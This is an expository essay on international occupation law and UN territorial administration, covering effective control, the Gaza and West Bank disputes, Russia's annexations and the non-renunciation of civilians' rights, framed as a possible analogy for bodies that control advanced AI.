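# Governing without consent: occupation law, UN territorial administration and what they imply for a steward of advanced AI

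## Occupation, international administration and trusteeship: the basic ideas

In a belligerent occupation, a foreign army governs territory it has taken control of in war, without becoming its sovereign. In international territorial administration, an international body governs a territory, usually for a limited period. Under both, people live under rulers they did not choose and cannot vote out. Since the late nineteenth century, states have written rules for such rulers, covering which laws they may change, what property they may use, whom they must feed and when they must leave. The League of Nations mandates and the United Nations trusteeship system rested on a related idea, that one power could govern a people on that people's behalf. A comparable problem arises for an AI steward, meaning a company, state or other body that holds decisive control over advanced artificial intelligence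 and says it does so for others.

### Sovereignty and the two laws of war

Sovereignty is a state's supreme legal authority over its territory and the people in it. A sovereign makes the laws, raises taxes, runs the courts and may cede land by treaty. Sovereignty is a legal title, so a government that an invader drives into exile still holds it, just as the owner of a stolen car still owns the car.

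An occupying power, or occupant, is a state that has placed foreign territory under the authority of its forces without becoming its sovereign. Following the US Defense Department's law of war manual, Dinstein's *The International Law of Belligerent Occupation* describes occupation as a three-sided relation between the occupying power, the sovereign it has temporarily ousted and the inhabitants. Whatever legal title it claims, the occupant's duties follow from its effective control, which is its factual ability to exercise authority over the territory.

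International law separates the rules on starting a war from the rules on conduct during it. The first (*jus ad bellum*) govern whether a state may use force; today the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The second (*jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law) govern how every party must behave once fighting has begun, whoever was at fault. Occupation belongs to the law on conduct. In the Hostages trial of 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals who had commanded in Greece and Yugoslavia. It held, in a passage that Dinstein quotes, that "International Law makes no distinction between a lawful and an unlawful occupant" in the duties that occupant and population owe each other. An aggressor that seizes a province and a victim of aggression that occupies territory while pursuing the attacker across the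 border therefore owe the inhabitants the same treatment.

### How occupation came apart from conquest

Eighteenth-century jurists had no such category. For Vattel, the Swiss author of *The Law of Nations* (1758), a victor who took a town acquired whatever rights the defeated sovereign had held over it. He urged moderation. Private owners should keep their land, and a conqueror who kept the sovereignty had to rule for the ends that civil government serves. But the inhabitants' political position went with the territory. Conquest, he wrote, "only subjects them to a new master". If an absolute monarch justly conquered a town that used to send deputies to a republic's assembly, the town lost that privilege, which Vattel attributed to the chance of war.

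Arai-Takahashi (2012), in *Preoccupied with occupation*, dates the change to the decades after the Congress of Vienna (1814–15), when Europe's governments wanted stable borders and ideas of national self-determination were spreading among their subjects. Earlier scholars give much of the credit to the German jurist August Wilhelm Heffter, who argued in 1844 that an occupant only suspends the ousted sovereign's exercise of its rights, unless it has defeated the enemy state so completely that no authority is left to resist (*debellatio*). Benvenisti, in *The Origins of the Concept of Belligerent Occupation*, distinguishes two duties in the resulting law. An occupant must protect the lives and property of the population, and it must respect the sovereign rights of the ousted government. These duties had unrelated intellectual and political roots. The second duty was owed to a government, which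 would matter a great deal for peoples whose governments Europe did not recognise.

Governments first tried to write the rules down at Brussels in 1874, on the initiative of Tsar Alexander II. Under the Brussels Declaration an occupant had to restore public order and keep the country's peacetime laws unless necessity required a change. The declaration never entered into force, but delegates at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 took it up again. Some wanted to drop the limit on changing laws and give occupants more freedom in exchange for specific obligations. Others said the limit was important to small powers. The delegates voted 13 to 10 to keep it, and a French compromise then incorporated it into what became Article 43, under which an occupant must respect the existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". The second conference, in 1907, barely changed the rules on occupation, which are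 Articles 42 to 56 of the 1907 Hague Regulations. Siegrist (2011) remarks in *The Functional Beginning of Belligerent Occupation* that the definition of occupation remained as vague as it had been at Brussels.

The two world wars showed how weak the Hague Regulations were. In the first, German authorities remade Belgium's administration and laws wholesale and deported civilians, whom the Regulations did little to protect. Dinstein observes that the Regulations concentrate on property and protect life and liberty only in abstract terms, and he writes that the Holocaust proved them of little relevance to a savage occupation. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 added detailed rights for protected persons, who are civilians in the hands of a power of which they are not nationals. It supplements the Hague Regulations without replacing them.

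### Which texts bind, and whom

A treaty binds the states that have joined it, while custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law, binds all states. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg held in 1946 that the Hague rules had become custom by 1939, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, confirmed this for the rules on occupation in 2004 and 2005. The Hague rules therefore bind even states that never signed them. Every state has joined the Fourth Geneva Convention. Protocol I of 1977 adds further rules on occupied territory, but a minority of states, including the United States and Israel, rejects important parts of it. Decisions of the Security Council bind all UN members.

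An ICJ judgment binds the states that were parties to the case. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body and is not binding, but it carries weight because it interprets rules that already bind states through treaty or custom, and because the Court usually follows its earlier opinions. The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), on Israel's conduct in the Palestinian territory it has occupied since 1967, relied repeatedly on the Court's 2004 opinion about the wall Israel was building there.

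Commentaries are not legally binding. The most influential come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025) describes the updated Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention as an "interpretive tool" for military lawyers, judges and officials. Scholars can reject the ICRC's readings. For example, its 1958 Commentary suggested that Article 44 of the Hague Regulations, which forbids an army to force inhabitants to give it military information, no longer served a purpose once the Convention existed, but Dinstein holds that the article remains in force.

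### Colonies, mandates and trust territories

None of these rules protected colonised peoples. European jurists treated sovereignty as a privilege of "civilised" states, so in their view an army that took land from other peoples had no sovereign's rights to preserve and could claim sovereignty through military occupation alone. Arai-Takahashi stresses that many such seizures came after the Brussels text, and some after the Hague conference of 1899, so timing does not explain the lack of protection. The Russian jurist Fyodor Martens argued that the rules did not restrain Russia in Bulgaria in 1877–78 because the Ottoman Empire did not count as fully civilised. Colonial powers also sometimes described colonial rule as a trust. At the Berlin Conference of 1885, delegates praised King Leopold II of Belgium as a trustee who was "civilising" the people of the Congo. He held the territory in effect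 as a private colony, and his agents subjected its people to forced labour and terror.

After the First World War the League of Nations distributed former German colonies and Ottoman lands among the victors as mandates. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the well-being of the inhabitants as a "sacred trust of civilisation". Britain received Palestine as a class A mandate, the category for communities that the Covenant provisionally recognised as independent nations, subject to outside advice "until such time as they are able to stand alone". Class B and C mandates, in Africa and the Pacific, involved closer control and no such recognition. Unlike a colonial ruler, the mandatory power acquired no sovereignty and had to report to the League every year. But as under colonial rule, outsiders judged whether a people was fit to govern itself, and the people had no vote in choosing those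 outsiders.

The UN Charter of 1945 replaced the mandates with a trusteeship system. Its declared aim was self-government or independence. A Trusteeship Council examined reports, received petitions and sent visiting missions. Eleven territories came under the system, and the last, Palau in the Pacific, became independent in 1994.

### Kosovo, East Timor and the other cases

In a transitional administration, an international body temporarily governs a territory. In June 1999, after NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, the Security Council placed Kosovo under UN administration by Resolution 1244. In October, after the East Timorese had voted to leave Indonesia and militias had devastated the territory, it did the same for East Timor by Resolution 1272. In each territory, the UN Secretary-General appointed a Special Representative, who claimed plenary powers, combining legislative, executive and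 judicial authority.

These missions had precedents, although several writers of the time called them unprecedented. *From Danzig to East Timor and Beyond* (Wilde, 2001) collects documents that place them in a longer history of international administration. The League governed the Saar after the Treaty of Versailles and the Amazonian district of Leticia in 1933–34, and the UN ran West New Guinea in 1962–63. Consent in such cases came mostly from states. Indonesia and Portugal agreed on the arrangements for East Timor in May 1999, and Yugoslavia's leaders accepted a peace plan for Kosovo that June. The East Timorese voted on their relation to Indonesia, but not on who should govern them in the interim.

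| Case | Dates | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
| West Bank and Gaza | From June 1967 | Israel as occupying power; Palestinian authorities hold limited powers under the Oslo Accords of 1993 and 1995; Israel withdrew its troops and settlers from Gaza by 2005 |
| Bosnia | From December 1995 | Elected institutions, beside an international High Representative |
| Eastern Congo (Ituri) | 1998–2003 | Uganda as occupying power |
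| Kosovo | From June 1999 | UN mission under a Special Representative; Kosovo declared independence in 2008 |
| East Timor | October 1999 to May 2002 | UN transitional administration under a Special Representative |
| Iraq | 2003 to June 2004 | United States and United Kingdom as occupying powers |
| Gaza since Resolution 2803 | From November 2025 | Board of Peace, which the Security Council welcomed as a transitional administration; Israeli forces held part of the territory at the outset |

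### The parts of a trust

The vocabulary of trusteeship comes from private law. Suppose a woman leaves money to a friend to manage for her nephew until he is twenty-one. The friend is the holder, or trustee, and must not use the money for his own purposes. The money is the property, the nephew is the beneficiary, the will sets the terms, and the trust ends when the nephew turns twenty-one. Until then, a court can hold the friend to account.

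An occupation can be described in the same way. The occupant is the holder of public property and the powers of government. In 2024 the ICJ described a duty to administer the territory for the benefit of the local population, which makes the inhabitants the beneficiaries. The Hague Regulations and the Fourth Geneva Convention set the terms. When the occupation ends, control must return to the reversioner, the party entitled to have it back, which is either the displaced state or the people whose territory it is, depending on one's view.

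An occupant differs from a private trustee in three ways. The woman chose her friend, but nobody with authority over the territory chose the occupant. A private trustee becomes the legal owner of what he manages, whereas an occupant gets no title. It has only a usufruct over public land, which is the right to use another's property and take its yield while preserving its substance. But an occupant is freer than a trustee in that it may exceptionally use public property for the needs of its own army.

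### Being bound and being entitled

Someone can owe duties toward a thing they hold without having any right to hold it. For example, a thief who takes a dog must feed it, but doing so does not make him its owner.

In 2024 the ICJ found nothing in the Fourth Geneva Convention or in custom that makes an occupant's powers and duties depend on how the occupation came about. Whether the occupant may be there at all depends on other rules, namely the ban on using force and on taking territory by force, and the right of self-determination (a people's right to decide its own political status). An occupant with no right to be present therefore still has its duties, because otherwise the inhabitants would lose their protection just when someone had wronged them. Nor can an occupant gain title to the territory by governing well or staying long. In the Court's account, the law has only "tolerated" its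 authority as a temporary state of affairs. Becker reports in *Introductory Note to Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices* that the judges found, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence was unlawful and must end as rapidly as possible. Until it ends, Israel still has all of an occupant's duties to the population.

A state can also lose its right to govern a territory that it still controls. South Africa governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966, but South Africa refused to leave, and in 1971 the ICJ advised that its presence was illegal. South Africa still controlled the territory and remained answerable for what it did there.

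Dinstein, writing before the 2024 opinion, objects to the phrase "illegal occupation". He considers it a myth that occupation is inherently unlawful or becomes so with time, and notes that the Security Council used the term "occupying powers" in Iraq in 2003 as a factual description. On his account, any illegality lies in the use of force that produced the occupation. He and the Court agree that the occupant has the same duties either way, but they disagree about the right to remain. The Court found that annexation and the denial of self-determination had made Israel's continued presence unlawful, without deciding who was to blame for the 1967 war.

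## Effective control and the irrelevance of claimed title

An occupant's duties begin when its army controls foreign territory. Under the test in Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, an army occupies the land that it has in fact brought under its control, but only those places where its authority "has been established and can be exercised". Article 42 does not mention who owns the land, why the army came or what its government calls the arrangement.

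The wording leaves open how much an army must do, because "has been established" describes something already done, while "can be exercised" describes an ability that an army may have without using it. Lawyers have therefore disagreed about whether an army must actually govern to become an occupant or need only be able to. Governments have a reason to prefer the narrower reading, which requires actual governing. According to *Occupation and Other Forms of Administration of Foreign Territory* (Ferraro, 2012), a record of expert meetings convened by the ICRC, most occupants have found some argument that the law of occupation did not apply to them, partly because they dislike the label.

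### Governing, or being able to govern

The narrower reading comes from the ICJ's 2005 decision in *DRC v. Uganda*. Ugandan troops had entered eastern Congo in 1998. The judges wanted evidence that these troops were not only stationed in particular places but had also substituted their own authority for that of the Congolese government. They found it in the Ituri region, where a Ugandan commander had created a new province and appointed its governor. Uganda was therefore the occupying power in Ituri, although it had set up no structured military administration there. At Kisangani airport, Ugandan forces had what the parties called administrative control, but the judges did not treat that as occupation. Siegrist notes that they asked whether authority "was in fact established and exercised", whereas the wording of Article 42 is "can be exercised". Because Uganda occupied Ituri, it was responsible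 there even for abuses by rebel groups acting on their own account, if it had failed to take care to prevent them.

The wider reading goes back to the Hostages trial of 1948. Partisans had at times controlled parts of Greece and Yugoslavia, but the Nuremberg tribunal held that the German occupation continued there because German troops could retake any area at any time. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view in *Naletilić*, a case against two Bosnian Croat commanders. The tribunal's guidelines require that the occupant have enough troops present, or be able to send them within a reasonable time. A battle area does not count as occupied, but once an occupation exists, sporadic local resistance does not end it, even if successful.

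Supporters of the narrower reading can also quote the Hostages judgment. In another passage, the tribunal described occupation as the exercise of governmental authority to the exclusion of the established government, and said that occupation presupposes an administration to preserve law and order. The two passages are consistent if an army must take over government to begin an occupation but afterwards needs only the ability to reassert its authority.

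The experts in Ferraro's record, who met in Geneva in 2008, unanimously rejected the ICJ's 2005 test. One pointed to Denmark in the Second World War, where the German army had complete military supremacy but chose to let the Danish government go on governing. Under the ICJ's test, Germany would not have occupied Denmark. The experts also feared that an invader whose troops had displaced the old authorities could avoid its duties by refusing to govern, or by installing a local government to do so on its behalf, leaving nobody responsible for the inhabitants. Judge Kooijmans had made a similar objection in his separate opinion in the Uganda case.

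One expert doubted the alternative because a test of mere ability seemed to him abstract and uncertain. Another answered that the test doesn't require proof that the foreign army governs, and that what matters is whether anyone has successfully challenged its ultimate authority over the area. This answer seems sound because such challenges can be observed, though it will be hard to apply while front lines are moving.

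| Situation | If an army must actually govern | If the ability to govern is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ituri under Ugandan forces | Occupied | Occupied |
| Kisangani airport under Ugandan forces | Not occupied, as the ICJ held | Probably occupied, if the Congolese government could no longer act there |
| Denmark while its own government still functioned | Not occupied | Occupied |
| Partisan-held parts of Greece and Yugoslavia | Doubtful | Occupied, as the Nuremberg tribunal held |

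### Limits on the test of ability

Most of the experts tied this ability to the army's presence in the area, because otherwise a great power might count as the occupant of every weak neighbour it could overrun. Naval or air power would not be enough, and most thought an occupation needs some foreign troops on the ground. The troops need not be everywhere, since an army may hold strategic places and send soldiers elsewhere when it has to. How many soldiers it needs depends on the terrain, the density of the population and the resistance it meets.

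Some experts went further and argued that an army is an occupant only if it can carry out an occupant's main duty under Article 43, to restore and ensure public order. One expert objected that duties follow from control, so an army that fails or refuses to carry them out still has control. Another suggested that duties can grow gradually, since nobody expects an army to run a country on the day it arrives, and many of the obligations require reasonable efforts, not a guaranteed result.

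The experts eventually agreed that a state can also occupy territory through local authorities, if it has overall control of them and they control the territory. They discussed Nagorno-Karabakh, which the UN General Assembly had treated as occupied by Armenia although local Armenian authorities ran it. They also accepted that an occupant may share power with local officials if the sharing is vertical, meaning that the officials act because the occupant allows it. Where the foreign army and the old government still compete for control, there is no occupation yet.

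Most of the experts also required that the local state has not consented to the foreign troops, a condition that Article 42 does not spell out. Consent must be genuine, valid and explicit. Several warned of "engineered consent", in which an intervening state arranges for a friendly authority to invite it in, and gave Panama and Czechoslovakia as examples. A powerful state can often obtain a signature, so this exception gives it a way to avoid the test.

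### Duties that begin before full control

The Fourth Geneva Convention makes it harder to say when an occupant's duties begin. Jean Pictet, who edited the ICRC's 1958 Commentary, held that the Convention's rules on occupation protect civilians as soon as an advancing army has them in its hands. On this view, a patrol that enters a village owes the villagers some of an occupant's duties, even if it leaves the next day. Otherwise, there would be a period when the old government could no longer protect people and the invader did not yet have to.

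A majority of the 2008 experts sympathised with Pictet, but none of them thought that all the rules would apply during an invasion. They proposed that prohibitions and individual rights should apply at once, and that the duties of a government should take effect as control increased. Two experts rejected the theory, arguing that the Convention has a separate section on occupied territories and that some of its rules make sense only for an army that controls the area. They worried that if the law applied without control, troops would be required to do things they could not do, and armies would then take the law less seriously. The tribunal in *Naletilić* had sided with Pictet in 2003, but the British military manual of 2004 dropped his theory.

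### Gaza after 2005

The same problem arises when an army leaves, as Israel's left Gaza in 2005. In its 2024 opinion, the International Court of Justice had to decide what duties Israel still had there. Starting from Article 42, the judges reasoned that a state occupies foreign territory "when, and to the extent that" it exercises effective control there. A state must bring territory under its control to become an occupant, but it may then be able to keep control without soldiers there, provided that it can enforce its authority, for example by making its physical presence felt within a reasonable time. The judges cited the Hostages case and *Naletilić* for this.

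They then considered an occupant that withdraws some or all of its troops. Such a state may still have duties to the extent that it "remains capable of exercising, and continues to exercise" elements of authority in place of the local government. This formula combines the two readings of Article 42, since after a withdrawal the state must both have the power to return and still be performing some government functions.

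The judges drew on two UN commissions of inquiry for the facts, which reported in 2015 and 2022. Israel controlled Gaza's airspace, territorial waters and land crossings. Large construction projects needed its approval, and it enforced a no-go zone inside the border fence. It also controlled the population registry, so no Palestinian in Gaza could get an identity card without Israeli approval. Egypt ran the Rafah crossing, but only people with passports could use it, and the authorities could issue passports only to people on that registry. The judges concluded that the withdrawal had not entirely released Israel from the law of occupation. Its duties had "remained commensurate with the degree of its effective control".

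The Court did not plainly state here that Gaza was still occupied, and Judge Iwasawa observed in a separate opinion that it had taken no position on the question. Other parts of the advisory opinion suggest that Gaza was occupied, because the Court treated Gaza, the West Bank and East Jerusalem as one territorial unit and applied its finding of unlawful presence to all of it. Longobardo (2025), in *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel*, reads the opinion as applying the law of occupation to the entire territory. Longobardo also reports that Vice-President Sebutinde would have refused to give any opinion, because she thought negotiations under the Oslo Accords should settle the matter.

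Israel maintains that its occupation of Gaza ended in 2005. Its Supreme Court accepted this in 2008, in a case about cuts to Gaza's fuel and electricity. The judges reasoned that Israel no longer had a military government there, kept no permanent force inside and could not maintain public order. But they found that Israel owed the inhabitants some duties because of the armed conflict, its control of the crossings and the dependence on Israeli electricity that decades of Israeli rule had created. In March 2025 the same court, rejecting a petition about humanitarian aid, again held that Israel was not occupying Gaza.

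Many of the 2008 experts would have agreed with Israel about the test, although the meeting did not set out to classify Gaza and the participants who mentioned it disagreed about its status. A large majority wanted the same criteria for the end of an occupation as for its beginning. On that view, the occupation is over if foreign troops leave completely, and any remaining duties need another legal basis. Some stressed that troops outside a territory cannot do what the law requires of an occupant, and that the law should never oblige an army to invade again to fulfil its obligations.

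That objection is convincing for some duties and weak for others. An army outside Gaza could not police the streets of Gaza City, which Hamas controlled from 2007. But Israel decided which goods came through its crossings, and it could let food and medicine pass without soldiers inside Gaza. If a state's duties are proportionate to its control, it must do only what its remaining powers allow. The experts who favoured a gradual build-up of duties at the beginning of an occupation used much the same reasoning.

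In October 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the scale to a case where control had increased. In *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), an advisory opinion on aid to the Palestinians, the Court found that Israel's effective control over Gaza had increased significantly since 7 October 2023, and that its duties, including supplying the population, had increased accordingly. The law of occupation still applied during the fighting, because an occupant at war inside the territory must follow both that law and the rules on combat. The judges accepted that intense fighting could affect what the occupant had to do in practice.

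In 2024 the judges did not list which duties belong to which degree of control, so their opinion gives little help to a military lawyer who wants to know whether an army must run hospitals or only let doctors through. In 2025 they identified a set of duties for Gaza, but only for a situation in which Israel's control had already grown. They also addressed the occupant's obligations but not its powers. The law of occupation permits an occupant to detain people for security reasons and to requisition goods. It would be odd for a state to keep those powers in full after most of its duties had ended, and the opinions do not address this.

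A graded rule also affects what a departing state will choose to give up. If it hands the population registry or the customs service to local authorities, its duties shrink, which the law should encourage. But its control, and with it its duties, may also shrink if it simply stops providing something that people have come to depend on. Under the Israeli Supreme Court's reasoning about electricity, however, past rule can create a duty that outlasts control.

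### The missing reversioner

The disputes over Gaza concern facts about control. For the West Bank, Israeli lawyers made an argument about ownership. In October 1967 the Israeli commander there issued an order that let Israeli advocates appear in local courts, because Arab lawyers had gone on strike. In February 1968 two magistrates, in Hebron and Bethlehem, gave decisions on the order, and Blum (1968), in *The Missing Reversioner*, took up the legal questions they raised. Yehuda Blum was then a young lecturer at the Hebrew University, and he later became Israel's ambassador to the UN. Before deciding whether the order was within an occupant's powers, he asked whether the law of occupation applied in the West Bank at all. His argument was that the West Bank had no reversioner, meaning nobody with a right to have it back. It runs as follows:

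1. The traditional rules of occupation assume that the army has ousted a legitimate sovereign, and that the army itself is a belligerent occupant. Their purpose is to preserve the territory for the sovereign's return.
2. Jordan was never the legitimate sovereign of the West Bank. When the British Mandate ended in May 1948, Transjordan (as Jordan then was) invaded in breach of the principles of the UN Charter. The armistice agreement of 1949 left all territorial claims open, so Jordan's annexation in 1950 could not give it title. At most, Jordan was itself an occupant.
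3. Since Israel ousted no legitimate sovereign in 1967, the rules that protect a sovereign's right to return do not apply.
4. The humanitarian rules, which protect the inhabitants, are separable from those rules and still apply.

Blum went further in a footnote. Courts usually decide territorial disputes by comparing claims, as the ICJ did in 1953 with the French and British claims to the Minquiers and Ecrehos islets in the Channel. He wrote that no state had a claim to the West Bank equal to Israel's, so Israel's possession might be "virtually indistinguishable from an absolute title". He said he could not explore this possibility further in the article.

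Shamgar (1971), in *Israel, Applicability of the Fourth Convention to Occupied Territories*, made the argument a government position. Meir Shamgar was Israel's attorney general and had been the army's chief lawyer in 1967. He quoted Blum and added that only Britain and Pakistan had recognised Jordan's annexation. He extended the conclusion to Gaza, where Egypt had ruled through a military governor and never claimed sovereignty. He argued that if the law did not require a legitimate sovereign, France would have had to treat Alsace-Lorraine as occupied land after recovering it from Germany in 1918, until a peace treaty settled the matter. In his view the Fourth Geneva Convention did not legally apply to the territories, but Israel would observe its humanitarian provisions in practice.

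Israel did not say which provisions it considered humanitarian. The omission mattered by the late 1970s, when its representatives argued that the Convention's ban on an occupant moving its civilians into occupied land protected only a legitimate sovereign, and so did not prohibit settlements in the West Bank.

Shamgar's 1971 position differed from his view in July 1967, when he told a parliamentary committee that the Hague Regulations and the Fourth Geneva Convention were the guiding rules. A military order that summer required the army's courts to give the Convention precedence over the order itself, but the army repealed that clause in December. Some scholars attribute the repeal to Blum's article, but the article appeared in July 1968 and discusses decisions from that February, so it could have influenced the repeal only if Blum's ideas had circulated earlier. In *An Article that Changed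 the Course of History?* (2017), Benvenisti calls Blum's conclusion hasty and writes that it would be distressing if the article had persuaded the government. Blum called this a frontal attack in his 2018 reply, *The Status of Judea and Samaria Revisited*.

### Why the earlier ruler's title does not matter

Israel argued that the Fourth Geneva Convention did not cover the West Bank if the territory was not Jordan's. The ICJ rejected this argument in 2004, in its opinion on the wall that Israel was building there. The Court's reasoning depends on Article 2 of the Convention. The article's first paragraph applies the Convention to any armed conflict between two or more states that have joined it. The second paragraph, on which Israel relied, adds that the Convention also covers occupation "of the territory of a High Contracting Party", even if nobody resists.

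The judges answered that the first paragraph was enough for the Convention to apply. Egypt, Israel and Jordan had all joined the Convention when they went to war in 1967, and Israel took the territory in that war. The second paragraph extends the Convention to occupations with little or no fighting, such as Germany's entry into Denmark, where resistance lasted only hours, and does not narrow the first. The judges therefore did not need to decide who had owned the West Bank before 1967. The International Court of Justice repeated this reading of the Convention in 2024.

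Article 47 of the Convention also counts against Blum, who cited it to show that humanitarian rules can be separated from rules that protect a sovereign. Under that article, protected people keep all the benefits of the Convention even if the occupant annexes the territory. Annexation is the strongest claim to title an occupant can make. If it does not remove anyone's protection, the weaker claim that the previous ruler had no title cannot do so either.

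Article 2 does not settle whether the Hague Regulations apply, and their text gave Blum some support. Article 43 opens with the authority of the "legitimate power" having "in fact passed" to the occupant. Blum relied on Gerhard von Glahn's 1957 treatise, which calls the ousted government the legitimate sovereign. But von Glahn used "legitimate" to distinguish that government from the occupant, and he did not recognise disputed territory as a separate kind of occupation. The words "in fact" suggest that Article 43 uses "legitimate" in the same way, since they make clear that only the exercise of authority has changed hands. Article 42, which defines occupation, does not mention legitimacy.

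Blum's reading would also be very hard to apply. Most wars over territory involve a dispute about who owns it. If the occupant could decide that its enemy had no valid title, the rules would lapse in many of the places where people need them most, and no judge would be available during the war to correct that decision.

Title still has some bearing, however, because the ICJ's formula is that a state occupies "territory that is not its own". An army that recovers its country's land from an invader is not an occupant there, and this seems the right answer to Shamgar's question about Alsace-Lorraine if France was the rightful sovereign in 1918. Cases in which two states each claim a place in good faith are harder. In one such case in 2004, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body set up after the two countries' war of 1998–2000, held that nothing in the Hague Regulations or the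 Convention confines occupation to territory with clear and uncontested title. Where one state had peacefully administered a place before the war and the other took it by force, the second state had an occupant's duties, even if a boundary ruling later awarded it the land. Peaceful administration before the fighting is much easier to establish than ownership, and on this test the West Bank was occupied whether or not Jordan owned it.

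Another reply accepts Blum's question but disputes his answer. By 1967 many states and lawyers held that sovereignty belongs to a people, not to the government that rules it. On that view the Palestinian people were the reversioner in the West Bank, whatever the defects in Jordan's title. Benvenisti takes this approach to occupation generally, and the ICJ's findings on Palestinian self-determination are consistent with it. This reply is independent of the one based on Article 2, which protects civilians whether or not there is a reversioner, while popular sovereignty provides a reversioner for when the occupation ends. The argument from popular sovereignty is more open to dispute historically, because in 1967 the law of self-determination was still developing and its application to occupied land was less settled than it is today.

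More recent defenders of Israel's claim have shifted their focus from Jordan's title to Israel's own. JCFA, a Jerusalem think tank, argues that under the principle of *uti possidetis juris*, new states inherit the administrative borders of the territory they emerge from. On this account, Israel inherited the borders of the British Mandate in 1948, and Jordanian and Egyptian control until 1967 did not alter its sovereignty. If this were right, the West Bank would be Israel's own land and Israel could not be occupying it. The Claims Commission's objection applies here, because Israel had not administered the West Bank before taking it in war. The argument also conflicts with the ICJ's finding that Israel has no right to sovereignty in any part of the occupied territory. Longobardo notes that the judges declined to assess historical claims, reasoning that armed force could not settle them in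 any case.

### When no government is left

Blum compared his case with Germany in 1945. Germany's forces surrendered unconditionally in May, the Allies dissolved its last government, and in June the four main Allied powers assumed supreme authority. Many lawyers concluded that this was *debellatio*, or total defeat, and that no German sovereign remained. On that view, there were no sovereign rights left for the Hague Regulations to preserve, and the Allies could dismantle Nazi institutions without regard to Article 43.

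The conclusion was controversial at the time. German scholars objected that the population was living under foreign rule whether or not it had a government of its own, and so needed protection at least as much. Max Huber of the ICRC wrote to the US secretary of state that a state that surrendered unconditionally had not given up the benefits of the Hague and Geneva conventions for its nationals. Von Glahn, writing twelve years after the war, counted four schools of thought on Germany's status. Allied practice therefore gives some support to *debellatio*, but lawyers never agreed on it.

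The Fourth Geneva Convention made the question much less important. Article 2 does not require the defeated government to survive, and under Article 47 people keep their protection when the occupant changes the territory's institutions or government. If the events of 1945 happened today, the Convention would protect the inhabitants from the moment they were in the hands of foreign troops. A strict duty to preserve a criminal regime's laws would still be hard to defend, so the Convention contains exceptions.

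In 2003 the Security Council described the United States and Britain as occupying powers in Iraq, even though they had destroyed its government. The 2008 experts reached a similar view about countries with no functioning government, agreeing that consent to foreign troops must be presumed absent there because nobody can give it.

The end of the occupation of Iraq was more disputed. In Resolution 1546 of June 2004, the Security Council endorsed an interim Iraqi government and declared that the occupation would end that month, but large numbers of American and British troops stayed. One expert called this a "notional" end. Most experts thought it would be difficult to oppose such a resolution, since states must carry out the Council's decisions even where the facts look different. Others replied that the Council can change the rules for a territory but cannot end an army's control by declaring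 it over. The second view fits Article 42 better, but the first probably better predicts how states will behave, so the Council is the one body whose declaration may in practice override the factual test.

### When the occupant says the land is its own

Russia declared Crimea part of its territory in March 2014 and did the same with the Ukrainian regions of Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia in September 2022. It therefore denies that it occupies any of them. But its army displaced the Ukrainian authorities during an armed conflict between two states that had both joined the Fourth Geneva Convention, and under Article 47 annexation does not remove anyone's protection. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly declared the 2022 annexations invalid by 143 votes to 5. Russia would have had an occupant's duties wherever its army was in control even without that vote, because Ukraine had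 peacefully administered these areas before the war.

Russia has never controlled all the land it claims. Its troops left the city of Kherson in November 2022, less than two months after the annexation, and Ukrainian officials returned. Russia still claimed the city, but under the second sentence of Article 42 it was no longer occupied. On the eastern bank of the Dnipro, where Russia's claim to title was the same, its troops remained and it still had the duties of an occupier.

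Before 2022, Russia denied that its forces controlled the separatist "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk, which makes the law on control through local authorities important here. In a decision published in January 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had effective control over the separatist-held areas from May 2014, because of its military presence and its decisive influence over the separatists. The court was deciding whether Russia had to answer under the European Convention on Human Rights, and its test for that resembles Article 42 but is not identical to it. The evidence of control would be relevant to both. Russia later relied instead on the claim that the same land was Russian.

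## Why people under control cannot sign away their rights

An occupant that cannot escape its duties by disputing who owned the territory may instead try to get a prisoner, a mayor or a defeated government to sign an agreement to a lower standard. Three articles of the Fourth Geneva Convention deal with this, each for a different kind of signatory.

Under Article 7, states may conclude "special agreements" on any matter, such as evacuating a besieged town or exchanging internees, but an agreement may not worsen the situation of protected persons or restrict their rights under the Convention. Under Article 8, protected persons themselves "may in no circumstances renounce" those rights, in part or in full. Article 47, which applies only in occupied territory, preserves the inhabitants' protection after annexation, a change of government, or an agreement between the occupant and the local authorities.

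The articles set a minimum. An occupant may promise people better treatment, but not in return for giving up their rights under the Convention. In *Non-Renunciation of the Rights Provided by the Conventions*, d'Argent (2013) explains that these rights remain available as a fallback whatever the person has accepted. A person also does not renounce a right by failing to use it.

Article 7 tests both whether an agreement harms the people it covers and whether it releases a state from something the Convention requires. The first test alone would have been too easy to pass, because an agreement can help people in some ways and harm them in others, and the harm may appear only later. The second test is simpler to apply. Such agreements are rare under occupation. Two enemies seldom occupy parts of each other's land, so the occupant has little to gain from a bargain about the treatment of civilians.

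### Why the drafters rejected even free renunciation

The drafters had the Second World War in mind. After France's defeat in 1940, the Vichy government agreed with Germany that a French mission would look after French prisoners of war. The mission replaced the United States, which had been inspecting their camps as a neutral power. Germany later offered many of these prisoners the status of civilian workers, with wages and more freedom of movement. Those who accepted lost the protection of the 1929 convention on prisoners of war. Governments had presented such arrangements as favours to the prisoners.

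These precedents all concern soldiers. The drafters had no similar record of civilians renouncing their rights, and d'Argent infers that they extended the rule to civilians on principle. In 1947 some government experts objected that a ban on unfavourable agreements restricted state sovereignty too much, and that it would often be hard to tell whether an agreement served people's interests. Delegates heard the same arguments at the 1949 diplomatic conference, but a large majority kept the ban. They also refused to limit it to "fundamental" rights, because they saw the whole Convention as a minimum.

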